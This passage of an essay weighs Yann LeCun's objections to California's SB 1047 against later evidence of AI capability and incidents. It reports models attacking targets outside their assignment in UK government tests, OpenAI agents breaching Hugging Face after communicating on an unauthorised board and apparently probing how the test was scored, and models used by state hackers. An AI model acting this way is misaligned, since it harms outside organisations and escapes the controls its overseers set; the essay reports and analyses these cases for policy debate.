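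Two years later, LeCun's position in that disagreement looks much weaker. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and measured at least 16 hours. The tasks are mostly in software, where models are strongest, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even so, an increase of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that supporters had wildly overestimated the next steps in AI.

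Cyberattacks are the closest match to the dangers in SB 1047. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The April 2025 version of those rules describes a model at this level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities.

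A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion, since making a model sound dangerous also makes it sound capable. But the UK's AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model, without being asked, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

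Models have attacked real organisations too. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

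No publicly known incident came close to meeting the bill's definition of critical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion resembles the conduct described in paragraph (C), because the agents acted with little supervision and a person who broke into a company's computers on purpose would have committed a crime. But that paragraph also required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and nobody has reported deaths or losses near that scale.

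SB 1047 could still have applied, because several of its duties did not depend on a critical harm. If the agents ran on a covered model, OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 23 July at the latest. If a breach of duty had caused loss of property, the Attorney General could also have sought a penalty.

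SB 53's reporting rule is narrower. When there are no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, it applies only if a model deceives its developer to escape controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increases catastrophic risk by doing so. A lawyer for OpenAI could have argued that the July intrusion did not qualify.

But the intrusion is poor evidence about the kind of liability LeCun's side feared. OpenAI was running its own agents on its own systems, so no stranger had misused or modified a published model. A closer case came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts, but a company that had published its model's weights could not have cut off their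 access that way.

The evidence on biological weapons is more favourable to LeCun. Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

LeCun had a stronger case in another part of the same post, where he accused supporters of "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". If open models are only about four months behind, anyone at a leading laboratory who expected a long period without a serious rival was wrong. A short lead also makes dangerous abilities harder to contain, since anyone may soon be able to download a model with similar skills. His criticism therefore gives supporters of regulation another reason to worry about the most capable open-weight models.

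### LeCun after Meta

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta and found a start-up, AMI Labs. It works on "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works instead of mainly predicting text. By March 2026 the company had raised about $1 billion, enough to pay for a training run above SB 1047's cost threshold. If the bill had become law, LeCun could have ended up running one of the few start-ups with enough money to train a model it covered.

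LeCun seems to have made no prominent statement about developer liability since the veto. Press reports on SB 53 quote Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, but not him. In November 2025, after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese hacking campaign, Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation of AI. LeCun told him on X that he was "being played" by people who wanted to use "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

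He had made much the same accusation in 2023, before Wiener wrote SB 1047, and neither the amendments nor the veto seems to have changed his mind. His technical view hasn't changed much either. In September 2026, in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He may be right, but SB 1047 didn't depend on human-level intelligence. A model that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous enough for the bill's purposes, even if it understands much less about the world than a person does.
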